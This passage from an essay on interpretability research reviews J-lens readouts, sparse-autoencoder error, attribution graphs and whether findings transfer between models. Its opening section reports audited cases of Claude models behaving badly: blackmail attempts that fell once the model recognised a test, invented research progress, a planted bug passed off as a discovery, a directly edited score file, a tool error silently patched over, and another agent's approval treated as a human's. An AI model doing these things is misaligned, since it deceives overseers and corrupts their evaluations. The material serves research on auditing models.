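| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Recognising the test was one reason the model didn't attempt blackmail. It can't have been the only one, because the model still refused in 93% of runs after ablation, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

The system card for Opus 4.5 describes a test in which an automated tester gave the model invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention them and reported made-up research progress instead. The top words in the J-lens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classified the results as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. From the text alone, the model would seem to be hiding bad news about Anthropic.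 The prompt injection explanation would account for why it ignored the results, but not for why it made up better news.

Four more cases come from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one that it could present as a discovery. In the J-lens output, "panic" ranked high at the comma where the plan changed, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In the other three cases, the model edited a score file directly, silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value, and treated another AI agent's approval as a person's. The J-lens showed words such as "manipulation", "hiding" and "fraud".

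These readouts are useful leads, but most don't meet the standard for an explained behaviour. A word can appear in the J-lens without affecting what the model does, as "Spanish" did when the model was continuing the passage. Gurnee and colleagues report an ablation for only one of the six incidents they took from Anthropic's audits, the blackmail scenario.

### Why narrow questions come first

To find out whether recognising a test affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, the researchers needed a scenario in which the behaviour might occur, a representation they could suppress, and a way to count the results. They didn't have to know how the model recognises a test, or what most of its other features do. Anthropic can prepare the tools during training, run such an experiment on a nearly finished model, and publish the results on release day.

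Researchers can't use these shortcuts to explain a whole model. At any one position, the J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a concept to enter it and can't predict whether a given task will depend on it. The J-lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs.

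Narrow tests are also better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. If suppressing a representation leads a model to attempt blackmail, researchers know that the representation affects that behaviour. But if the J-lens shows nothing suspicious, the model may still have an unwanted tendency that bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this could happen if training has reinforced misbehaviour until it is automatic, much as continuing a text in Spanish is. They therefore don't recommend relying on the J-lens alone to monitor a model.

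### Time left in service

Each of these studies appeared while people could still use the model it examined. The Claude retirement dates in the table below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from endoflife.date, an independent tracker. They apply to Anthropic's own service, and some partner platforms keep different schedules. The GPT-4 date is when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, though developers could still use it after that.

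| Model | Release | Study | Delay in days | Retirement | Days left after the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 6 June 2024 | 450 | 30 April 2025 | 328 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 78 | 21 July 2025 | 426 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 October 2024 | 27 March 2025 | 156 | 19 February 2026 | 329 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 280 | 30 November 2026 (scheduled) | 147 |
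| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 264 | No date set | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 224 | 22 January 2027 (scheduled) | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 151 | 5 February 2027 at the earliest | At least 214 |

If $D$ is the delay and $S$ the time left in service, the share of a model's service life that had passed when the study came out is

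$$\frac{D}{D + S}$$

This share was 15% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 32% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 66% for Sonnet 4.5. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, particularly because the studies had different aims. The share for Opus 4.6, which appears in the same study as Sonnet 4.5, was at most 41%.

Both Sonnet models had successors long before their retirement dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 3 Sonnet as Anthropic's mid-sized model a month after the 2024 study. Anthropic had released two successors to Sonnet 4.5 by the time the J-lens study appeared. The second, Sonnet 5, came out six days before the study. When Templeton and colleagues reissued their 2024 study as a preprint in May 2026, Claude 3 Sonnet had been out of service for ten months.

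Anthropic also waited less time for its findings than the publication dates suggest. Dehaene and Naccache were discussing the J-space results with one of the researchers at the end of May 2026, over a month before publication, and Anthropic may have had useful findings much earlier.

### What outsiders cannot check

Nanda's replication on Qwen supports the J-lens as a method, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the spider or blackmail experiments on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the drawbacks of retiring models, but it has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models available again.

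Anthropic also decides which results to publish. It published results that reflect badly on its own models and commissioned reviews from people who were free to disagree, but readers can't tell how many internal investigations found nothing, or found something the company preferred not to discuss. The published cases may be those where the tools worked best. They cover a few dozen behaviours at most, in models that handle a very wide range of requests.

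Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. OpenAI published another study of a production model in June 2025, 13 months after releasing GPT-4o. Its researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice in a narrow area, which made the model behave badly in general. They then used an SAE to find a "toxic persona" feature that controlled much of the effect. Google DeepMind's large public suites are for Gemma, not for Gemini, its commercial model. In January 2026, some of its researchers described probes that read Gemini's activations to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Such probes can be valuable to the company without explaining how Gemini works. In his review, Nanda wrote that he would like to replicate the J-lens to audit Gemini and expected it to be moderately useful.

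## How much of a well-studied model remains unexplained

No model discussed so far has a complete catalogue of its parts, and the time since a model's release doesn't show how close researchers are to completing one. Measuring what existing explanations fail to reproduce shows this more directly.

### Splicing a reconstruction into GPT-4

One such test, splicing, replaces a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of them and measures the rise in loss. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this with OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4. This SAE reconstructs the whole residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network.

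When a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Yet the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss when compared with a baseline that sets the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure because zeroing the activations damages the model so much.

### Converting loss into compute

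The conversion relies on the regular way in which loss falls as developers spend more compute on training. Suppose that loss $L$ depends on compute $C$ as

$$L = A\,C^{-0.05}$$

where $A$ is a constant. The exponent is an illustrative value, not one measured for GPT-4. If splicing raises the loss from $L$ to $L'$, the equivalent cut in compute is

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{L'}{L}\right)^{1/0.05} = \left(\frac{L'}{L}\right)^{20}$$

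A 12% rise in loss is equivalent to cutting training compute roughly tenfold, since $1.12^{20} \approx 9.6$. A fairly small increase in loss can therefore cancel the benefit of most of the compute used to train a model.

The 98.2% figure is high partly because zeroing does so much damage. If a 12% rise in loss is only 1.8% of that damage, then zeroing adds almost seven times the model's normal loss.

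Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A more realistic formula includes this irreducible loss, $E$:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Only the second term depends on compute. If $E$ is half of the normal loss, a 12% rise in the total is a 24% rise in the part that compute can reduce. With the exponent still at 0.05, that would be equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of $1.24^{20}$, or about 74.

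But that calculation combines an exponent from one formula with an irreducible loss from another. Fitting the second formula to the same models would give a larger exponent. If half the loss is irreducible, an exponent of 0.1 gives the same slope near the model's actual compute, and the compute is cut by a factor of $1.24^{10} \approx 8.6$. The estimate is therefore fairly stable as long as both numbers come from the same fit.

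### Newer figures for feed-forward layers

A measurement from November 2026 uses a different unit. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 36 layers. For each layer they calculated the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat y \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar y \rVert_2^2}$$

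Here $y$ is the output of the feed-forward layer, $\hat y$ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and $\bar y$ is the average output. A perfect reconstruction scores 0%, and a transcoder that always outputs the average scores 100%.

Their best transcoder left 27% of the variance unexplained, averaged across layers, with 360 active features per token. The existing standard method left 32% unexplained, even though it used 452 features per token. Both figures exclude tokens with extreme activations, and almost all of those tokens were the first in their text.

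The middle layers were much harder to reconstruct than the rest. With ten active features in each layer, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last. The new method lets the transcoder use more of its features where they help most, but this reduced the unexplained share in layers 15 to 19 by less than two percentage points.

Variance doesn't convert directly into loss or compute, and a splice can raise the loss much less than the one in GPT-4 did. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), replacing a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small with a transcoder raises the loss by only 0.0035. If the normal loss is about 3 and the exponent is 0.05, that is equivalent to losing about 2% of the training compute. This test is easier than the one in GPT-4 because the transcoder replaces only what one layer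 adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest intact.

### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

A larger dictionary might be expected to remove the error eventually. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs that suggests otherwise. For SAEs with 32 active features per token, it works out at about

$$\text{unexplained share} \approx 0.20 + 0.10 \left(\frac{n}{16\ \text{million}}\right)^{-0.16}$$

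where $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary. An SAE with 16 million features leaves 30% unexplained, and one with 160 million would still leave 27%. The first term, 20%, doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary at all. This is an extrapolation, but the formula fits the data substantially better with a constant term than without one. Gao and colleagues suggest that the constant may come from noise, or from structure of a kind that an SAE can't represent. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

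Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the unexplained variance "dark matter" and examine what it consists of. They used the public SAE suites for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each activation $x$ they calculated the error $e = x - \text{SAE}(x)$, then looked for the single matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

$$e = Bx + r$$

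The linear error, $Bx$, is the part of the SAE's error that a matrix can predict from the activation $x$, and the nonlinear error, $r$, is the rest. If an SAE always missed the same direction, for example, its error would be entirely linear, because a matrix can compute the activation's component in that direction.

About half of the error could be predicted linearly, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. SAEs with different numbers of features tended to have large errors on the same tokens.

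In the middle layers, a larger dictionary with the same number of active features reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same. As an invented example, a small SAE might leave 30% of the variance unexplained, with 15% linear and 15% nonlinear, while a much larger one might leave 22%, with 7% linear and 15% nonlinear. The nonlinear error did fall a little in some other layers, but those layers had too few SAEs to be sure.

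Engels and colleagues think the linear error includes features the SAE hasn't learned yet, while the nonlinear error mostly doesn't. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part and found only a modest difference. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret.

They also replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with an SAE's reconstruction of them, then added back one part of the error at a time. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error can't just be noise that the model ignores. A better way of choosing the active features reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If this holds for larger SAEs, more computing power alone won't complete a catalogue of the model's parts.

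### What attribution graphs leave out

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku included the transcoder's errors in its attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the study's methods paper, represents each error as an error node, with arrows leading to later features but none leading into it. Researchers can therefore see that something influenced the answer, but not what it was or where it came from.

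In one case, the researchers asked Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with odd spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

Even moderate errors add up along a chain of steps. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure this:

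- The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from features or words of the prompt, not from errors.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that researchers can follow all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error.

For one example prompt, a graph for a smaller, 18-layer model scored 0.80 on completeness but only 0.61 on replacement. Replacement is lower because the unexplained share compounds along a chain of steps. If 80% of the input is explained at each step, 64% is explained after two steps and 41% after four. Transcoders that each cover a single layer produce longer chains, so on the same prompt they scored only 0.37 on replacement, despite scoring 0.78 on completeness.

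The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns, which they take as given from the original model. They show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" influenced the answer. It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which an induction head uses to find the right word. Researchers had already explained this mechanism in much smaller models with older methods.

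The same thing happened when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for words that follow "(B)", but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may give an answer because something has suppressed a feature that would have prevented that answer.

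These gaps help explain why the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes that figure as hard to quantify, and it depends on which prompts the researchers chose and what they counted as satisfying. Even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

It can also be hard to tell why a search for a feature failed. The researchers found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Haiku hadn't planned a rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

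### Four kinds of remainder

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. An explanation can miss something at each step, so there are several ways to measure how much remains unexplained.

| What remains unexplained | How researchers measure it | Result |
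|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | Compare the reconstruction with the real activations | 27% for feed-forward layers in Qwen3-8B-Base (Zhuo and colleagues) |
| Loss | Splice in the reconstruction | GPT-4 does as well as a model with 10% of its compute (Gao and colleagues) |
| Components without a good description | Test the descriptions | Nearly all neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023; about 30% in Cammarata's looser 2026 audit |
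| Behaviours | Try to explain individual answers | About three-quarters of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*) |

These findings come from different models, but the measures can give conflicting results even for a single model. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of only 11.5%. When it replaced all the feed-forward layers at once, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on just half of the test prompts, because small errors in early layers changed the input to later ones. The prompts were also fairly difficult, because the researchers had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or was very confident about.

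*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests a simpler replacement for feed-forward layers in Gemma 3 4B, which keeps only the most active neurons and applies a trained linear correction to their combined output. This left much more variance unexplained than a transcoder did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones. Some of the variance that transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on what the model writes.

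Gao and colleagues tried to measure loss and the quality of descriptions together in GPT-2 small. They wrote simple rules, based on short sequences of tokens, for when each SAE feature should be active, then spliced the predicted activations into the model. This worked better than a weak baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens. In GPT-4, they judged that many of the activations they sampled were still too mixed in meaning.

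Researchers can also explain a behaviour without explaining most of the variance in a model's activations. Anthropic's spider experiment worked, for example, although the J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations.

### Whether a small remainder matters

Splicing experiments average the loss over ordinary text, so rare behaviour barely affects the result. If a mechanism matters for one token in a million, and leaving it out adds 10 to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. Splicing the transcoder into GPT-2 small raised the loss by 350 times as much. An explanation could therefore score very well and still omit a mechanism that makes the model dangerous in unusual circumstances. The malware example gives some reason to expect this, since the transcoder did worst on a strange prompt with a harmful purpose.

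*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* makes a similar point about safety checks. It says there is a very significant chance that the method would miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing wrong should change people's minds only a little. Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that the method would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability only to

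$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 7.7\%$$

A method that found the mechanism 90% of the time would lower it to about 1.1%. (These detection rates are invented. The success rate of a quarter for prompts is not a measured rate of catching dangerous mechanisms.)

Much of what remains unexplained may be unimportant. Many of the features active on any prompt do obvious jobs, such as detecting that a question is about numbers, and the neuron experiment suggests that some of the missing variance hardly affects the output. Researchers can also calculate the reconstruction error for each input, so they know when to distrust an explanation. For example, the graph for the malware request was clearly a failure because it was full of error nodes.

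Error nodes don't mark what the graphs leave unexplained about attention. The graphs copy the original attention patterns, so the graph in the "Aunt Sally" example can look complete even though a step is missing.

How much the unexplained part of a model matters also depends on what people want to do with the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The unexplained part matters little to someone who only wants to change one known behaviour, but much more to someone who wants to predict behaviour on any input, because a new input may activate an unexplained mechanism.

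Anthropic's researchers hope to close the gap by working on the known faults of their method. Zhuo and colleagues have since reported that their transcoder gives graphs with higher completeness and replacement scores. But the transcoder imitates only the feed-forward layers, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

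## Whether findings carry over to newer models

Even an incomplete account of an old model can save time on a new one if the two work in similar ways. How much time depends on what carries over. If the exact components carry over, researchers can look up a neuron or attention head in the old account and expect to find its counterpart in the new model. If only the algorithm carries over, they know what to look for but have to find the parts again. If only the method of analysis carries over, they have to repeat the analysis, though probably faster than the first team did.

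### The same design trained twice

The smallest change that researchers can make is to the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* treats this as the best case, since neurons that don't match between two runs of one design are unlikely to match between different designs. The researchers took each neuron $i$ in one GPT-2 model, searched four other models for the neuron with the most similar activations, and calculated

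$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$. The second term is a baseline that uses random mixtures of neurons, because among so many candidates something will correlate by chance. If a neuron's best match correlates at 0.8 on average and the best mixture at 0.25, the excess is 0.55.

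The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most of these universal neurons have a clear function. Some respond to a particular letter or to medical text, and one lowers the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years.

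*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal at later checkpoints, and that ablating them significantly raised the loss. But so few neurons are universal that a neuron-by-neuron catalogue of one GPT-2 would be nearly useless for another GPT-2, let alone for a newer model.

Matching neurons one to one may be too strict a test, because one model might use a single neuron for a concept that another spreads over three. Features, which can span many neurons, seem to match better across models. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* described the features its method learned as largely universal between different models, although those models were very small. But Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the failures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs),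 so two sets of learned features can differ even when the underlying models do not.

Larger patterns also recur. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a small model's attention heads respond to different kinds of token. It reports an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of models trained from different seeds, but examines only one of those models closely.

### Later in training, and at other sizes

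Attention heads are easier to match by what they do. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested this on 1-back heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. For a text of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that the head gives from token $i$ to the token before it. A head that always looks one token back scores 1.

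Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random seeds for each size. The heads appeared at almost the same time in all the models, around training step 1,000, or after roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves of attention to the previous token over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. The heads formed slightly earlier and became more selective in larger models.

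Where the 1-back heads formed varied much more than when they formed. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and positions differed even more between model sizes. So researchers who have studied one Pythia model know when to look for these heads in another, but only roughly where. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what the model uses them for.

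*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that attention heads that seem to help resolve ambiguous words, a less basic skill, appeared at similar points in training in the 14-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models.

Tigges and colleagues studied whole circuits in Pythia and concluded that an analysis of a small model can remain informative about larger models and later stages of training. They reasoned that the algorithm for choosing between two names stayed the same even when the attention heads that carried it out changed. But GPT-2 medium seemed to choose names somewhat differently from GPT-2 small, and He, Wu and colleagues found that even models that differed only in their random seed needed different numbers of heads.

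All of these models are tiny by current standards. The best-known attempt to extend this work to a large model is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a 2023 paper by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind. They studied Chinchilla, a private model with 70 billion weights, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They wanted to find out how Chinchilla selects the correct letter in a multiple-choice question when it has the knowledge needed to answer.

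The methods carried over well from small models to Chinchilla, though there was no known circuit for multiple-choice questions to reuse. Lieberum and colleagues calculated each component's direct contribution to the answer, then patched activations, and found a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers that produced the correct letter. Some of the heads attended to the correct option's label, apparently by using its place in the list, such as "second item". Even in the same model, this explained only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random letters.

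### From a base model to its fine-tuned versions

Much more should carry over when developers train an existing model further, because the new model starts from the old weights. A simple test is to insert the base model's SAE into the fine-tuned model and measure how much the loss rises. In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that SAEs transferred well from base to chat versions of Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but badly for the original Gemma 2B. The weights of the two Gemma versions differed unusually widely, so how much the weights change probably matters more than whether the model was fine-tuned.

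*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares single neurons before and after fine-tuning in models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden flaw, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. If so, knowing what a neuron did in the base model makes it easier to work out what it does in the fine-tuned one. The neurons also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

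Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning supports the same conclusion. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so the old mechanisms were probably still there.

Fine-tuning may also change only a small part of a model. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compares models before and after safety training. Copying the activations of about 5% of neurons from the later version into the earlier one reproduced over 90% of the safety performance. This result covers only safety, and the other 95% of neurons may have changed in ways that affect other behaviour.

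Deliberately flawed models may be easier to interpret than other models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in the activations, which simple tools can detect. They suspect overfitting, because mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the biases. They warn that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models fine-tuned more broadly, such as chat assistants.

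### Different architectures

Studies of fine-tuning within one model family don't test whether findings carry over to a different design. State-space models, such as Mamba, replace attention with a running summary of the text so far, so they have no attention heads to compare with a transformer's. *Towards Universality*, a 2024 comparison of Mamba with a transformer, trained SAEs on both and found that, at least at a small scale, most features in one had a similar feature in the other.

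A mixture-of-experts design is a smaller change. In preliminary audits, Cammarata found neurons about as easy to interpret in these models as in ordinary ones, and he reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. The detailed evidence is due in a companion paper. In October 2026, Hindustan Times cautioned that it was too early to tell whether his approach would scale to frontier models. Even if the audits hold up, they show that one method works on many models, not that a neuron in Kimi K3 has a counterpart in other models.

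Reasoning models raise a different problem, because their architecture is usually ordinary and only their training is new. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, suggests that this training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already had. They identified kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an earlier result, and found directions in the base model's activations that trigger them. Adding these directions at suitable moments, on about 12% of tokens, recovered up to 91% of the reasoning model's advantage on mathematics questions.

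This is encouraging for anyone who has studied the base model. But 91% was the best result, and the tests covered only mathematics. The information about when to intervene came from the reasoning model, and a study of the base model would have missed it.

### Induction heads, the most portable finding

Researchers have found induction heads in more kinds of model than any other mechanism in these studies, so they give a good idea of what successful transfer looks like. These heads continue repeated sequences, so to find them in a new model, researchers write a sequence of $m$ random tokens twice in a row and calculate for each head

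$$I_h = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=m+1}^{2m-1} A_h(i,\; i-m+1)$$

For token $i$ in the second copy, position $i - m$ holds the same token in the first copy, and position $i - m + 1$ holds the token that followed it. With $m = 4$, for example, the first token repeats at position 5, and an induction head should attend from there to position 2. A head that always does this scores 1. The test takes minutes on a small open-weight model and requires only the model's attention patterns.

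Trott uses induction heads to illustrate a theory of when findings should generalise. The theory starts from the fact that the order of heads within a transformer layer is arbitrary. Head 6 in layer 5 of one model has no special relation to head 6 in layer 5 of another, even if the models share a design and training data. Researchers therefore need other ways to judge whether two models have the same circuit, and Trott proposes five.

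| Kind of match | Question | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the components do the same job? | Yes, in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | Do they form at a similar point in training? | Yes |
| Positional | Are they in a similar place? | At a similar relative depth |
| Relational | Do they connect to other components in the same way? | Yes, each depends on a previous-token head |
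| Configurational | Do they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations? | Trott gives no evidence |

Trott considers only the functional match strictly necessary, and treats the others as additional evidence that two circuits are alike. The theory also gives some guidance on which findings to expect in other models. Induction depends on token order, which every language model has to handle, and copying a repeated sequence directly helps predict the next token. A mechanism that researchers define in terms of a human concept is not guaranteed to be useful in this way, so it may not appear in other models.

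The induction algorithm found in transformers carried over to Mamba, although the components that carry it out could not, because Mamba has no attention. *Towards Universality* found induction circuits in Mamba with a structure analogous to the transformer version. The one difference is in timing, as Mamba writes information about a token into its running summary at the following position.

A mechanism found in every model can still serve different purposes in different models. For example, many researchers had believed that few-shot learning came from induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt traced it mainly to function vector heads. Assuming that induction heads did the same thing in every model would have saved time but given the wrong answer. Researchers can find a known component in a new model with little effort, but they still have to intervene on it to establish its role.

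### The case for analysing each model afresh

Findings from old models may be of little help with new ones. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* points out that if circuits were completely different in every model, it would make less sense to spend a lot of manual labour on their details. Researchers would then do better to build automated methods and run them on each new model.

Safety is another reason to study each new model separately, since a mechanism found in every model is unlikely to be what makes one of them unusually dangerous. An auditor wants to know what is peculiar to the model being audited, perhaps because of one bad batch of training data, and a catalogue of universal mechanisms doesn't cover that. This argument seems to me persuasive for audits but much less so for general understanding, which is mostly about the mechanisms that models share.

 

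Model diffing is a compromise between the two positions. Anthropic compares it to the tools programmers use to review an update, which let them read the 50 lines that changed instead of the million that didn't. Earlier diffing studies mostly compared a model with its own fine-tuned version, and a project by Anthropic Fellows extends the idea to harder comparisons. The analogy is imperfect because programmers wrote the unchanged lines and can usually explain them, while nobody has a full explanation of the original model.

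Trott considers the objection that automation will make generalisation unnecessary, and replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how models resemble each other. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't show that generalisation would still shorten the delay. If a program could explain any new model from scratch in a week, applying findings from older models would no longer save much time.

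### How much would have to carry over

Suppose that a full account of a model takes one team $T = 60$ months, and that a share $s$ of the work carries over to the next model. The team keeps pace if it can do the rest before another model takes the lead, after an interval $I$:

$$(1 - s)\,T \le I \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s \ge 1 - \frac{I}{T}$$

At the recent median of seven weeks, or about 1.6 months,

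$$s \ge 1 - \frac{1.6}{60} \approx 97\%$$

Smaller shares leave the team well behind.

| Share that carries over | Work left on the next model | Changes of lead in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 months | 37 |
| 50% | 30 months | 19 |
| 90% | 6 months | 4 |
| 97% | About 7 weeks | 1 |

The 60 months are an assumption, and probably an optimistic one, since InceptionV1 still has no complete catalogue after 12 years. If an account took 24 months, the required share would be 93%. If it took 60 months but each model led for almost a year, as GPT-4 did, the required share would be 81%.

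No experiment has measured $s$, the share of the work. Experiments have measured the share of neurons with a match, for example, or the correlation between two training curves. Only 1.3% of neurons match between GPT-2 models, but $s$ could be higher, because a team that already knows the algorithm and has the tools might finish analyzing the second model in much less time.

The share that carries over will also vary from one replacement to the next. In eight of the 17 changes of lead after GPT-4, the new leading model came from the same company as the old one. Even if those eight changes required no new work from the team, about 95% would have to carry over in the other nine for the team to keep up on average.

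Another simplification is that the formula treats whatever carries over as free, when someone has to check that it did. If checking takes a fraction $c$ of the original work, the condition becomes

$$(1 - s)\,T + c\,s\,T \le I$$

With $c = 1\%$, the required share rises to 98%. If $c$ is above 2.7%, the team can't keep pace even if everything carries over, because checking alone takes more than seven weeks. The test for induction heads takes far less time than that, but repeating the interventions that established a circuit's role may not.

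The calculation also assumes that there is only one team, that it never gets faster, and that it starts with a full account of some earlier model, which nobody has. More teams could cover more models but would do less about the delay. Five teams, each taking every fifth model, could keep up if 87% carried over, but each account would arrive 35 weeks after its model took the lead, when the fifth successor took over. A faster method would help with both problems. At 37 times the speed, one team could explain each new model within seven weeks without carrying anything over.

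## Changes of method that undo earlier conclusions

Findings about one model help explain the next only if they describe the right parts. Since 2022, language model researchers have changed their minds twice about which parts those are. They switched from studying neurons to studying learned features, and a growing number are now returning to neurons. Both changes cast doubt on older results, even though the models had not changed.

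### From neurons to features

In 2022, Anthropic published two papers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online series on interpretability, and they supported different approaches. *Softmax Linear Units*, from June, changed the function that each neuron applies to its input, and more of the neurons came to match concepts that people could recognise. *Toy Models of Superposition*, from September, used tiny networks to show how polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, arise. The September paper had much more influence. If large models overlap their features in the same way, labelling single neurons is close to hopeless, and researchers have to separate the features first.

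Results from actual language models seemed to confirm this in 2023. Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron in a one-layer transformer 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which, as Cammarata explains, meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored far higher. That year, GPT-4 could describe almost none of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

Neither result was direct evidence of superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that superposition is only one explanation for polysemantic neurons. There was also contrary evidence at the time. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only $k$ neurons to detect a property of the text, and even with $k = 1$ they found neurons highly relevant to particular features.

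*Complete or Sparse* (2026) suggests how both observations could be right. In its theory, if the concepts in the data are sparse and activations can't be negative, the best code gives single neurons clear meanings. With too few neurons, the best code spreads each concept over many of them, and SAEs are designed for that situation. Which case applies to a large language model depends on how many concepts it has per neuron, which nobody knows.

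### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

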